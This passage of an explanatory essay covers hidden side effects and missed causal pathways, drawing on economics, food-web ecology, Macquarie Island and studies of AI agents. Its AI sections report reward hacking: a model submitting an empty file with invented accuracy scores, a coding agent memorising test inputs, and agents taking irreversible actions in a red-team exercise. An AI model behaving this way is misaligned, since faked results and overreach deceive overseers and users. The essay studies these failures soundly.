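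*The value of information and the value of awareness* describes a related trade-off, in a model where the value of becoming aware of a possibility and the value of information add up to a constant. In the running example with k = 0.8b, learning both b and k is similarly worth a total of 32.72 in either order. Learning b first lowers the result by 10.8, and learning k then raises it by 43.52. Learning k first raises the result by 32, and learning b then adds only 0.72.

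### Two hidden effects that nearly cancel

Information about one hidden effect can also make the result worse if there are others. Suppose b is 10 and each unit of action has two hidden effects, a benefit of 5 and a harm of 6. The net harm is 1 per unit, so the best action is 9.

| What the agent knows | Action | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hidden effect | 10 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Only the benefit | 15 | 22.5 | 18 |
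| Only the harm | 4 | 28 | 12.5 |
| Both | 9 | 40.5 | 0 |

An agent that knows neither effect can make two large mistakes that almost cancel, so correcting only one leaves the other with nothing to offset it. Since the loss is half the square of the remaining error, learning about one effect increases the loss whenever the other works in the opposite direction and is more than half as large. If both effects are harms, or both are benefits, learning about either one always reduces the loss.

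Economists call this pattern the theory of the second best, which goes back to Lipsey and Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted in 1973). An economy has to meet several conditions to reach the best outcome. If it can't meet one of them, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, when there are two or more violations, removing one may not help, and adding another may even improve the outcome.

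A monopoly whose factory pollutes a river produces less than a competitive industry would, to keep its price high. The pollution is a separate reason to produce less. If a government breaks up the monopoly but leaves the pollution untaxed, output and pollution will both rise, and people may be worse off overall. An official who knows about the monopoly but not the pollution is in the same position as the agent in the second row of the table.

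Economists disagree about how worrying it is to correct mistakes one at a time. Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, a government that can reach neither the best outcome nor the second best should still follow the ordinary rules piece by piece. Lipsey disagrees in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), maintaining that the effect of any one change depends on its context. He had already objected in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) that general rules for piecemeal improvement often come from models with false assumptions and only a few of the real distortions.

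The two-effect example gives some support to both. Suppose the agent learns of a harm of 6, and the other hidden effect is equally likely to be a benefit or a harm of any given size. Correcting for the 6 then reduces the expected loss by 6²/2 = 18, however large the other effect is. In that case Ng is right that one should correct what one can. But if there is reason to expect an offsetting benefit of more than 3, correcting for the harm alone increases the expected loss.

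One reason mistakes can cancel is that somebody has already adjusted the action by trial and error. A farmer who has settled on a good amount of fertiliser over many seasons, without knowing why it works, probably has mistakes that cancel. If the farmer then reads about one harmful effect and cuts back by the full amount that effect alone would justify, the harvest will probably suffer. The case for correcting each error when it is found is stronger for an agent that chose its action purely by calculation, because it has no such history.

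The same reasoning applies to rules of conduct. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues, against the usual view, that this reasoning affects which abstract principles people should adopt, as well as which policies would put them into practice.

### More capable AI agents and the true goal

Experiments on AI agents mostly vary model size, training or the amount of planning. They rarely vary only what the agent knows about the direct effect, and they usually give the agent a flawed reward. They are still relevant because an agent indifferent to k makes the same choices as one ignorant of it, so the covariance condition applies to both.

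In the classic experiments, from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They trained the agents on nine flawed rewards and scored them on the true one. For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents got a lower true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly and the agents' behaviour clearly changed.

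In the traffic simulation, for example, the true goal was short journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the cars. Agents with small neural networks eased their cars onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped theirs on the ramp. Traffic on the highway then went faster, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

One experiment by Pan and colleagues comes close to giving an agent better information about b. In an epidemic simulation, the agent set the level of social distancing and could see test results but not the true number of infections. Its reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out the political cost. When the team increased the rate of random testing, the agent's own reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Larger networks in this simulation imposed restrictions before the public could see signs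 of an outbreak, which has a political cost, and better testing may have led the agent to do the same. The true reward fell because the agent's reward left out the political cost, so telling the agent about that cost would not have changed the result.

More recent work separates an agent's knowledge from its objective. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), an agent navigates between two simulated rooms joined by a door. It plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. The agent reached more of the nearby goals when its model's one-step predictions were more accurate, but this didn't hold for distant goals. It reached 80% of the distant goals with the least accurate of three models, and 26% and 14% with the two more accurate ones.

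In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) traced the problem to how the planner measured its distance from the goal. The measure stopped rising at about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so from far away the planner could improve its score by moving in the wrong direction. Singh then kept the most accurate model unchanged and replaced the measure with a learned estimate of how many steps remained. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%, and the most accurate model became the best planner, so the fault was in the objective. The experiment covers one simple environment, with one training run per model, but it shows how a designer can test whether the objective is at fault by holding the agent's knowledge fixed and changing only what it maximises.

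More capable language models do not consistently produce worse results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a full specification and a set of visible tests. A hidden set of tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so they did better on the true goal. Extra rounds of search did not reliably close the gap between the two scores and sometimes widened it. Some of that gap must come from inability to write large programs rather than from gaming the tests, although one agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs.

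*EvilGenie* (2025) found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less on programming problems, but that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. The results don't rule out that capable models still cheat just as often, but on harder problems.

The type of training seems to matter more than capability alone. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which had then learned mostly from examples, took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone straight to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero worked out that the checking program never opened the model file it was supposed to produce, so it submitted an empty file with invented accuracy scores, evidently knowing what it was leaving out. Across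 all 13 models tested, 72% of the episodes with shortcuts included an explicit justification. The two DeepSeek models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap, but ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

An agent can also reason well about an objective that is too narrow. In public goods games, each player earns the most by keeping money that would do the group more good in the common pot. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that ordinary language models cooperated about as well as people do, while models with extra training in reasoning often failed to sustain cooperation. The reasoning models used strategies that made sense for the individual player but harmed the group.

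A more direct way to tell ignorance from a wrong objective is to inform the agent and see whether its behavior changes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) did this with machine-learning tasks that contained tempting shortcuts. Telling agents what counted as a valid solution lowered the cheating rate, which had been above 50%, by about 6 percentage points, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 points. So ignorance of the rule does not explain why most of these agents cheated.

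Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, got a larger response. In their Boat Race game, an agent should complete laps of a small track but earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 on the true goal when it had to work out the aim itself, and 22 when told to complete laps. The related model with extended reasoning scored 48 without being told. The explanation closed more than half the gap between the two models, so not knowing the aim was a large part of the Instruct model's problem, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that a missing explanation is not the main problem. The Instruct model's reward also rose when it knew the aim, so it had been playing badly before, rather than trading the true goal for reward.

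When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the same game, the reward rose to about 22 while the true score stayed near 0. The models stepped back and forth on one tile. Completing laps would have earned more even under the flawed reward, but the models never tried it during training, so they could not learn this. The flawed reward and the models' failure to learn this both contributed to the result. Stepping back and forth earned reward immediately, so the models stopped exploring for better strategies.

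Errors in an agent's model of the world can also make more planning harmful, even when the reward is correct. *HaM-World* (2026) reports tests of an agent that used a learned model to plan ahead on four simulated control tasks. The agent did best when it planned between 6 and 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, results on three of the four tasks were between 9% and 86% worse than at the system's normal setting of 6. Longer plans are more affected by the model's errors, which would make this a case of ignorance. But good long plans are also harder to find, and the planner's search budget did not increase with plan length, so some of the loss may come from inadequate search.

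## How to judge whether an agent has missed a pathway

An agent with no *M* in its diagram can't report that *M* is missing, so the designer has to judge whether it is. It helps to know how often indirect effects have been large in similar settings, and what led people or machines to overlook them. Ecologists have the best figures on frequency, because they have spent decades studying how adding or removing one species affects another.

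### How often an indirect effect reverses a direct one

A wildlife manager culls a predator every year, expecting its prey to increase. But the predator may also eat the prey's competitors, in which case the cull helps them too. Ecologists call a small, sustained change like this cull a press perturbation.

The sign of an indirect effect is the product of the signs along its chain. Sparrows reduce insects and insects reduce grain, so the two negative signs multiply to a positive one, and sparrows increase grain by this route. Sparrows also eat grain, so their total effect on the harvest depends on the size of each effect. If an extra sparrow eats 1 unit of grain but also eats insects that would have destroyed 2 units, the harvest gains 1 unit.

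A food web with dozens of species has too many chains to add up one at a time. Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009), in *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, used matrix algebra instead:

1. Put the direct effects in a matrix C. Each entry is the effect of slightly more of one species on the growth rate of another.
2. Add a small, constant inflow I of one species. The populations shift by some amount ΔB until growth is zero again, so C·ΔB + I = 0.
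3. Solving this gives ΔB = −C⁻¹·I. The entries of −C⁻¹ are therefore net effects, which include every pathway between two species.

The team did this for nine unusually well-measured food webs: a Scottish estuary with 86 species, an English stream with 31, and seven webs of soil organisms. In 40% of the predator–prey links (22% to 46% depending on the web), the predator's net effect on its prey was positive, so a manager who culled the predator to help that prey would have ended up with less of it.

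In the running example, a reversal like this corresponds to k being greater than b, but smaller hidden effects also lead to the wrong amount of action. Montoya's 40% leaves out links where indirect effects weakened or strengthened the direct effect without reversing it, so it probably understates how often a manager who knew only the direct effect would choose the wrong amount.

The 40% figure, though, comes from a calculation, not from observed reversals. It assumes small changes to populations near equilibrium. For the estuary, the team estimated the strength of each feeding link from the body sizes of predator and prey. In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that if the strengths of the direct interactions are known only to within a factor of ten, one often can't tell whether a species will increase or decrease in the long run. He also warned that short-term observations are a poor guide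 to long-term results. *Causal links indicating ecosystem functioning in food webs* (2025) still describes the mixture of direct and indirect effects as a severe limit on prediction.

Field experiments are a useful check. In *Indirect Effects in Marine Rocky Intertidal Interaction Webs*, Menge (1995) analysed studies from 23 rocky shores where ecologists had removed or added species. Indirect effects accounted for about 40% of the resulting change in the community (range 24–61%). The most common type was keystone predation, in which a predator helps a weak competitor by eating a stronger one.

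The two 40% figures measure different things, although Montoya and colleagues suggest they may reflect similar phenomena. If indirect effects make up 40% of a change and all oppose the direct effect, the direct effect still determines the direction of the change. Menge's figure may also be high for a species picked at random, because he found that researchers had tended to start with the species responsible for most of the indirect effects.

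The evidence is mixed on whether the danger grows with the number of connections. On shores with more species, each species took part in more indirect effects, but the share of change due to indirect effects stayed about the same. In seven of Montoya's nine webs, disturbing a highly connected species had smaller net effects on the others than disturbing a poorly connected one, probably because many pathways partly cancel, as the two hidden effects of 5 and −6 did earlier. By contrast, if a specialised predator declines, nothing else may hold back its one prey. *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs* (2017) found that moderate links between local food webs made a model's behaviour easier to predict.

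A weak direct effect is a better warning sign. Montoya and colleagues found that reversals were associated with weaker direct effects in seven of the nine webs, which makes sense because indirect effects can more easily outweigh a weak direct effect. A designer should therefore be most suspicious of an action that has a small known benefit but disturbs something large.

These rates show that in a densely connected system, a designer shouldn't assume reversals are very rare. But they come from ecosystems, where species constantly eat and compete with one another, so they give no reason to think that 40% of business decisions or software changes backfire.

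### Cats, rabbits and a virus on Macquarie Island

A missed pathway can be hard to identify even afterwards, as happened on subantarctic Macquarie Island. Feral cats there were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, a programme to eradicate the cats ran from 1985 to 2000. The direct benefit came quickly, and in 2000 grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in over 80 years. But rabbit numbers then rose steeply, and the rabbits stripped much of the vegetation.

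Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the removal of the cats. In their account, the action *a* is removing cats, *M* is the number of rabbits, and the hidden effect is the damage rabbits do to plants.

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, replied that the supply of Myxoma virus had declined at the same time. Staff had released the virus almost every year since 1978 to kill rabbits. Supplies became irregular in 1999. The manufacturer produced its last batch in October 2000, which expired in April 2002, and the island ran out in 2006. Dowding's team thought the rabbits had increased through some combination of less virus, fewer cats, a mild climate and plentiful food after two decades of plant recovery.

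They also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had lived on the island for about 60 years when people introduced rabbits, and the rabbits flourished anyway. There were about 130,000 rabbits before the virus arrived, according to a University of Waikato blog. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat up to 13,700 rabbits a year, but Dowding and colleagues pointed out that 2,000 adult females could produce almost 40,000 young a year.

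Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, answered that the early cats had plenty of seabirds to eat. By 1997 the seabirds were scarce and the cats lived mainly on rabbits. They also reran their model for 1991–2006, adding the number of rabbits staff had hit with virus-soaked pellets each year. Removing the cats accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits with one set of population estimates and 40,000 with another. The virus had a significant effect only with the first set, and they called that effect small.

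That description is misleading, because the virus figure is the effect of a single hit. In the first model, removing the cats raised the logarithm of rabbit numbers by 0.165, and each virus hit lowered it by 0.00034. About 485 fewer hits a year would have had the same effect as removing the cats. A drop of that size is plausible, since the scale on the chart of yearly hits runs to 1,600. The data include only about six years without cats, and in four of those the virus is almost absent from the model. Removing the cats probably contributed to the damage, but these data can't show how much.

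There may be no single correct way to divide the blame. Rabbits with the disease go blind, which probably made them easier for cats to catch, so each control may have made the other more effective. The same difficulty arose with Pearl's patient, whose cure needed both the drug and aspirin.

The managers knew of the pathway. The 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned, in a single sentence according to Bergstrom and colleagues, that rabbits might increase. It also budgeted for the virus, a separate control that the planners relied on to keep *k* small, but did not foresee that the virus would become unavailable. A designer who finds that a plan already mentions a side effect should still ask what is limiting that effect and how long the limit will last.

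### What makes indirect effects hard for people to see

Experimenters can build a system with a known indirect effect and see whether people notice it. Often the effect comes from other people changing their behaviour. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) had players vote on which of two games to play. One was a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by being selfish but both would gain from cooperating. The other reduced the payoffs from both choices, but reduced the payoff from selfishness more.

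The following payoffs, invented for illustration, show how this works. The tax is 1 on cooperating and 4 on being selfish:

| Your payoff, without tax → with tax | The other player cooperates | The other player is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 9 → 8 | 3 → 2 |
| You are selfish | 11 → 7 | 5 → 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but it also changes each player's best choice from being selfish to cooperating, so each gets 8 instead of 5. The tax looks bad to anyone who assumes that behaviour will stay the same. Its direct effect is −4, and its hidden effect, from the change in behaviour, is +7.

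In the experiment, a majority voted against the policy that would have helped them. They underestimated how much the other players' behaviour would change, and the researchers found that these mistaken beliefs affected the votes. The players could see all the payoffs but had failed to work out this consequence of them. A designer can check for this by asking the agent for a separate forecast of what others will do with and without the policy.

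Delay causes trouble even when the rules are simple. In the "beer game" in Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next, and orders take several weeks to arrive. Customer demand rises once, then stays level. Players ran short, ordered more, and forgot about the beer already on its way, so shortages turned into large surpluses. Their costs averaged about ten times the lowest achievable level. Many blamed erratic customer demand, much as an agent with no *M* blames the weather for a bad harvest.

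In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) had players manage a stock of goods and varied both the length of the delay and how strongly the players' decisions fed back on sales. Players coped well with the easy versions but did much worse as either feature increased. In the hardest versions, many would have done better with a rule that made no attempt at control.

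Such failures need not come from greed or inexperience. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) tested people who mostly worked in Norwegian fisheries. Each managed a simulated fish stock alone, with no rivals to race against, but they still tended to build too many boats.

In *The Logic of Failure*, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes his studies of larger systems. In one, participants tried to help herders in a dry part of Africa by fighting the tsetse fly and drilling wells. The herds grew for a while, but then the cattle ate the pasture bare and the groundwater ran low. Each measure worked as intended, and its success caused the later harm. Joachim Funke used much smaller systems of equations, in which he could add or remove side effects and keep everything else the same. Extra side effects generally made a system harder to understand and control. More connections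 can therefore make a pathway harder to notice, although, judging by the food webs, they don't always make its effect larger.

None of these experiments can give a base rate, because the experimenter put the trap there on purpose. They also took place in short sessions with modest stakes, though this may matter less than one might fear. Ambuehl and colleagues report that raising the stakes by orders of magnitude reduces biases in reasoning only slightly, if at all, and that psychology experiments lasting days or weeks often gave the same qualitative results as single sessions. How a problem is presented can matter more, because people more easily leave out a cause that nobody names. In a well-known problem about mammograms, for example, people tend to neglect how rare the disease is, but they do so less when the problem explains that benign cysts cause the false positives.

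### What good performance reveals about an agent's model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the claim that an AI agent with good results must understand the causes at work. The result applies to an agent that makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, such as someone fixing a variable at a new value or shifting it. For almost all decision problems that meet the paper's conditions, one can reconstruct the causal diagram behind the outcome, along with its probabilities, from the agent's choices.

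The proof uses the agent's choices under mixtures of these changes. The best decision switches at certain proportions, and from those we can calculate the probabilities in the diagram. If the agent is only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small, and it may miss weak arrows.

Ambuehl and colleagues cite this theorem as covering any agent, human or artificial, that generalises well. But it requires that the agent's decision not affect the outcome through the environment, so it doesn't cover hidden pathways. A system that labels photographs meets this condition because its label doesn't change what is in the photograph. Killing sparrows violates it because the action affects the insects (the arrow from *a* to *M*), which in turn affect the harvest.

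Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt narrowed this gap in 2025 for agents whose actions do affect their environment. If an agent can reliably reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can extract from its behaviour a model of how its actions change the environment. The longer the goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the model. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not contain such a model. But the result assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, so it gives no assurance about an intermediate variable that the agent can't see.

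Ashton, in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), shows how much difference visibility can make. A simulated dog wants to go for a walk in the sun. High air pressure brings sunshine and a high barometer reading. The dog can also press a button that sets the barometer to high, but this doesn't change the weather.

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, on this problem, ten times each. When the dog could see the true pressure, neither algorithm pressed the button. When the pressure was hidden, DQN pressed the button in all ten runs and then went out without a coat, for an average reward of 2.05. A2C learned to wait for a high reading and averaged 4.15.

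Here the agent acted as if there were an arrow that didn't exist, which is the opposite of missing a pathway, but the likely cause is still relevant. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which in this set-up did not include the agent's earlier actions, so it couldn't tell genuine high readings from ones it had produced itself. Ashton offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and the problem is a toy one. But it suggests that a designer should check what an agent can observe and whether it keeps track of its own effects, as well as how well it scores.

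### Missing information or conflicting goals in language-model agents

Language-model agents now often share budgets, calendars and code, so one agent's action can affect the outcome through its effect on the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The coordinator did better in all four simulated settings.

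Conflicting goals alone can't explain the gap, because the users' requests competed for the same resources whether the coordinator or the team handled them. The difference was that the team split the requests, the information and the responsibility between several agents. The experiments help show which of these mattered.

In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, then rebook whoever they displaced. In half of the scenarios, the facts about each patient's urgency arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. For 80% of the patients the team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end. In 57% of cases, the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. The Opus agents mostly had enough information, but they chose later appointments over displacing somebody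 that day. For Claude Sonnet 5, missing information was a bigger part of the problem, because a single agent had all the facts for only 47% of the missed patients.

The remedy that Paliskara and colleagues tested fits this diagnosis. They gave the teams stricter instructions, including a rule against substituting anything for a same-day visit. The instructions contained no facts about any patient, but they raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. Opus 5 did about equally well whichever other instructions accompanied the rule. Sonnet 5 succeeded 92% of the time when the agents also had to act on information from other callers, such as relatives, and 83% when a different instruction replaced that requirement.

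Missing information mattered more when agents placed group orders and bookings. One user in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of cases, somebody sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67%. Agents that had received the request honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that had not. When the team reran failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5% came out right with nothing changed, and 73.1% did when the software made agents read their messages first.

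In a third setting, where agents shared a computing budget, many agents failed to take responsibility. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

So the agents in *Worse Together* lack some information, but mostly facts that another agent already had. The paper doesn't test whether an agent can foresee a causal pathway that nobody has mentioned. Neither does a test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which skybrian-links quotes. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different language, without knowing at first that the others existed. Because the copies were unaware of each other and also had conflicting tasks, the design can't separate the effects of the two.

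Agents can interfere with each other even when they share a goal. In the CooperBench experiments, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, two coding agents sharing a task did worse than one agent working alone. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates one possible reason. Groups of nine agents saw the same record and decided whether to request an option called A, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents also saw the same number, and 7.25 when each agent saw a different number.

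The same 24 numbers appeared in both conditions, and almost the same number of agents requested A, so the different numbers evidently helped by making choices within a group less similar. An agent that reasons correctly from shared evidence can still fail if it doesn't allow for other agents reasoning the same way, and more evidence about the resource would not fix that.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes closest to observing missed side effects directly. It describes a two-week exercise in which researchers tried to make interacting agents misbehave. According to SoylentNews, Natalie Shapira and colleagues found agents taking irreversible actions without recognising that they were exceeding their competence. Two agents conversed for at least nine days and wasted computing resources. The researchers were looking for failures, so these cases don't show how common such failures are.

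A cleaner test would be to ask agents, before they act, to list what else their action will change, and then tell only some of them about the pathway. This would separate agents that had missed the pathway from those that listed it and acted anyway.

### A checklist

A "yes" to any of the first seven questions is a reason to measure the total effect before letting the agent do more, though it doesn't prove that the agent has missed a pathway. The last question is for an agent that has already done harm.

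1. Is the known benefit small compared with the size of what the action disturbs?
2. Does the action remove the only thing, or one of very few things, that holds something else in check?
3. Does the plan rely on a separate safeguard to keep a known side effect small, and could that safeguard fail or run out?
4. Will people or other agents behave differently because of the action? Ask for a forecast of their behaviour with and without it. If the two forecasts are identical, find out why.
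5. Could the effect take longer to appear than the agent's track record covers?
6. Is the intermediate variable invisible to the agent, or does the agent keep no record of its own past actions?
7. Do the agent's good results all come from conditions much like the ones it already knew?
8. Did the agent have the relevant fact when it acted? If it did, examine its objective, its instructions and who was responsible before giving it more information.

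## How to measure an effect the agent does not know about

An agent can keep getting bad results without learning why. In the running example, with b = 10 and k = 3, the agent chooses 10, expects 50 and gets 20. Suppose it attributes the missing 30 to bad conditions and concludes that it would get −30 even if it did nothing. Its forecast becomes −30 + 10a − a²/2. The constant doesn't change which action is best, so the agent chooses 10 again, forecasts 20 and gets 20. The revised model will fit perfectly as long as the agent keeps choosing 10.

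An official who blamed a poor harvest on drought and had just as many sparrows killed the next year would be in the same position, and more years would only make the official more confident.

### Mistakes that experience doesn't correct

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) calls such a situation a steady state. The agent in the paper isn't sure which causal model is true, so it gives a probability to each one it considers. It chooses the action that looks best given those beliefs, counting both the immediate payoff and the value of what it expects to learn. In a steady state, what the agent observes after acting doesn't change its beliefs, so it takes the same action next time.

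One example is an imaginary tribe that prays before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. Skipping a single prayer would disprove the belief, but the tribe never skips one because it expects disaster, so every sunrise it sees fits both its model and the true one.

Another example is the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. He expected fewer snakes, but people began breeding them for the money, some escaped, and the number in the wild rose. This was not a steady state, because the governor's model couldn't explain the increase. He dropped the model and withdrew the bounty.

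The governor recovers only because Halpern and colleagues specify that he adopts the true model once his first one fails. The agent in the running example was also surprised when it received 20 instead of 50, but it adopted another wrong model. A surprise is evidence that part of the model is wrong, but it doesn't show which part.

If chance affects the results, an agent may never settle. In a third example, an agent chooses between left and right, each of which succeeds half the time. The agent considers only two models: either right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, or the reverse. When it chooses right, it succeeds half the time, as the second model predicts, so it eventually switches to left. Left also succeeds half the time, as the first model predicts, so the agent eventually switches back, and it keeps switching forever.

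Ambuehl and colleagues describe a closely related concept from economics, Ran Spiegler's personal equilibrium. An agent fits a wrong causal diagram to data that its own actions produce, and those actions look best according to the fitted diagram. In Spiegler's example, a person can take a food supplement that hides a symptom of a disease but has no effect on the disease, and the person believes that the symptom causes the disease. If they rarely take the supplement, the symptom and the disease appear together, so the supplement seems worth taking. If they always take it, the symptom is no longer correlated with the disease, so the supplement seems useless. They end up taking it some of the time.

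*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines the other concept, which includes personal equilibrium as a special case. Here the agent's belief only has to fit the data better than the other beliefs it considers possible. (The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares predicted probabilities with actual ones.) Suppose that results vary by chance, and that the agent in the running example rules out any baseline below −20. It will settle on −20 and keep forecasting 30, although it gets 20 on average. No other belief it considers possible fits better, so it will keep choosing 10. A designer therefore can't count on persistent errors to make an agent rethink its model.

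Some wrong models do little damage. If the agent had blamed the benefit per unit instead of the baseline, it would have inferred from its result of 20 that b is 7. It would then have chosen 7, which is the informed best action, and received the 24.5 it forecast, because a harm proportional to the action changes the result exactly as a smaller benefit per unit would. But an agent that has measured b directly, perhaps by checking how much grain sparrows eat, has no reason to doubt that b is 10, so its knowledge of the direct effect can keep it from finding the right action by accident.

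*On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a false causal belief can happen to do no harm. People forecast inflation from the growth of the money supply. They believe that employment is an independent cause of inflation, when in fact inflation affects employment. If only unexpected inflation affects employment, their forecasts are correct, because their own forecasting removes the link between money growth and employment that would have misled them. If expected inflation affects employment as much as unexpected inflation does, and the chance variation in inflation and employment is equally large, their forecasts respond to money growth only half as strongly as they should.

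In *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023), Spiegler studies people who mistake a correlation for an effect of their own action. Acting on the mistake can change the correlation, which sometimes eliminates the loss from the mistake. This protection holds when some people control for everything that others base their actions on, but it can fail completely when different people control for different things.

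### Comparing two levels of the action

The effect can be measured by varying the action and comparing the final outcomes, without identifying *M*. According to the agent's model, raising the action from 9 to 10 should raise the result by 0.5, from 49.5 to 50. In reality it lowers the result by 2.5, from 22.5 to 20. The difference is −3, so each unit of action does 3 units of harm that the agent doesn't know about. The agent's explanation, bad conditions, can't account for this difference, because a baseline of −30 would lower both results equally.

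A designer who doesn't trust the agent's forecast can still use the test. The result is better at 9 than at 10, so the agent should do less. The designer needs the forecast only to work out k.

The agent has little reason to run the test. With its revised model it expects 19.5 at 9 and 20 at 10, so it expects to lose 0.5 and learn nothing from each trial at 9, when in fact each one gains 2.5. Halpern and colleagues also model an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. This agent gives each action some probability of producing a result it can't explain, and puts a value on such a discovery, so it might well give up 0.5 to try 9. But they point out that such exploration is attractive only when the familiar options yield little, so an agent that is satisfied with its results won't explore, and the designer will usually have to order the test.

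The test measures the hidden harm only between the two levels compared. In the earlier threshold example, the action did no hidden harm up to 8, and each unit above 8 did 20 units of harm. Comparing 9 with 10 gives k = 20, and subtracting that from b gives an action of −10, when the best action is 8. It is safer to use the estimate only to decide which way to change the action, then move part of the way and test again. If the designer then compared 7 with 8, the results would match the forecast exactly, and the designer would know that the harm starts above 8.

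Real results also vary by chance. Suppose individual results have a standard deviation of 10, and the designer tries each level in 100 cases. The estimate of k then has a standard error of about 1.4. The loss is half the squared error, so if k is 3, an agent that uses the estimate loses 1 on average, compared with 4.5 if it ignores the hidden effect. Moving the levels further apart makes the estimate more precise. If the designer compares 5 with 10, the gap between forecast and result is five times as large, so the standard error of k falls to about 0.28 with the same number of cases. However, the designer may miss a threshold between levels that are far apart.

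### What a fair comparison requires

First, the designer has to assign levels to cases at random. If the agent chooses the level, it may choose 10 when conditions look good and 9 when they look bad. If good conditions add 5 to the result, going from 9 to 10 then appears to raise the result by 2.5 instead of lowering it by 2.5, and the designer concludes that the hidden effect is a benefit of 2 per unit. The designer would then tell the agent to do 12 units, which is further from the best action than before.

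The designer must also wait for the hidden effect to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a write-up of a workshop of experimenters from online platforms, reports that a change in how a social media platform ranks content takes about a month to produce half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its long-term level exponentially, a one-week test catches about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%. If the true k is 3 and the hidden effect has the same delay, the one-week test would give an estimate of 0.45.

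Finally, the hidden effect must not spill over to the cases used for comparison. Suppose that half the farms in a district kill one more unit of sparrows, and the extra insects spread evenly over all the farms. Both groups then suffer the same extra damage, so the farms that killed more sparrows do better than the others by exactly the 0.5 the agent forecast. The test would find no hidden effect, even though the extra insects harmed every farm.

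| Comparison of 9 with 10, when k is 3 | Apparent change in the result | Estimate of k |
|---|---|---|
| Fair test | −2.5 | 3 |
| The agent chooses 10 when conditions are better by 5 | +2.5 | −2 |
| Only 15% of the hidden harm has appeared | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| The hidden harm spreads evenly over both groups | +0.5 | 0 |

The usual way to handle spillover is to randomise larger units, such as whole districts. The writer Gwern randomised by day to test banner ads on a personal website, because ads might put readers off sharing a page, which would reduce visits from people who had never seen the ads. Comparing readers who saw ads with readers who didn't would miss this effect. Gwern switched the ads on and off for the whole site for nine months and found that they reduced total traffic substantially. The experiment could have understated the effect, since a page shared one day may bring visitors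 the next.

### When a marker improves and health gets worse

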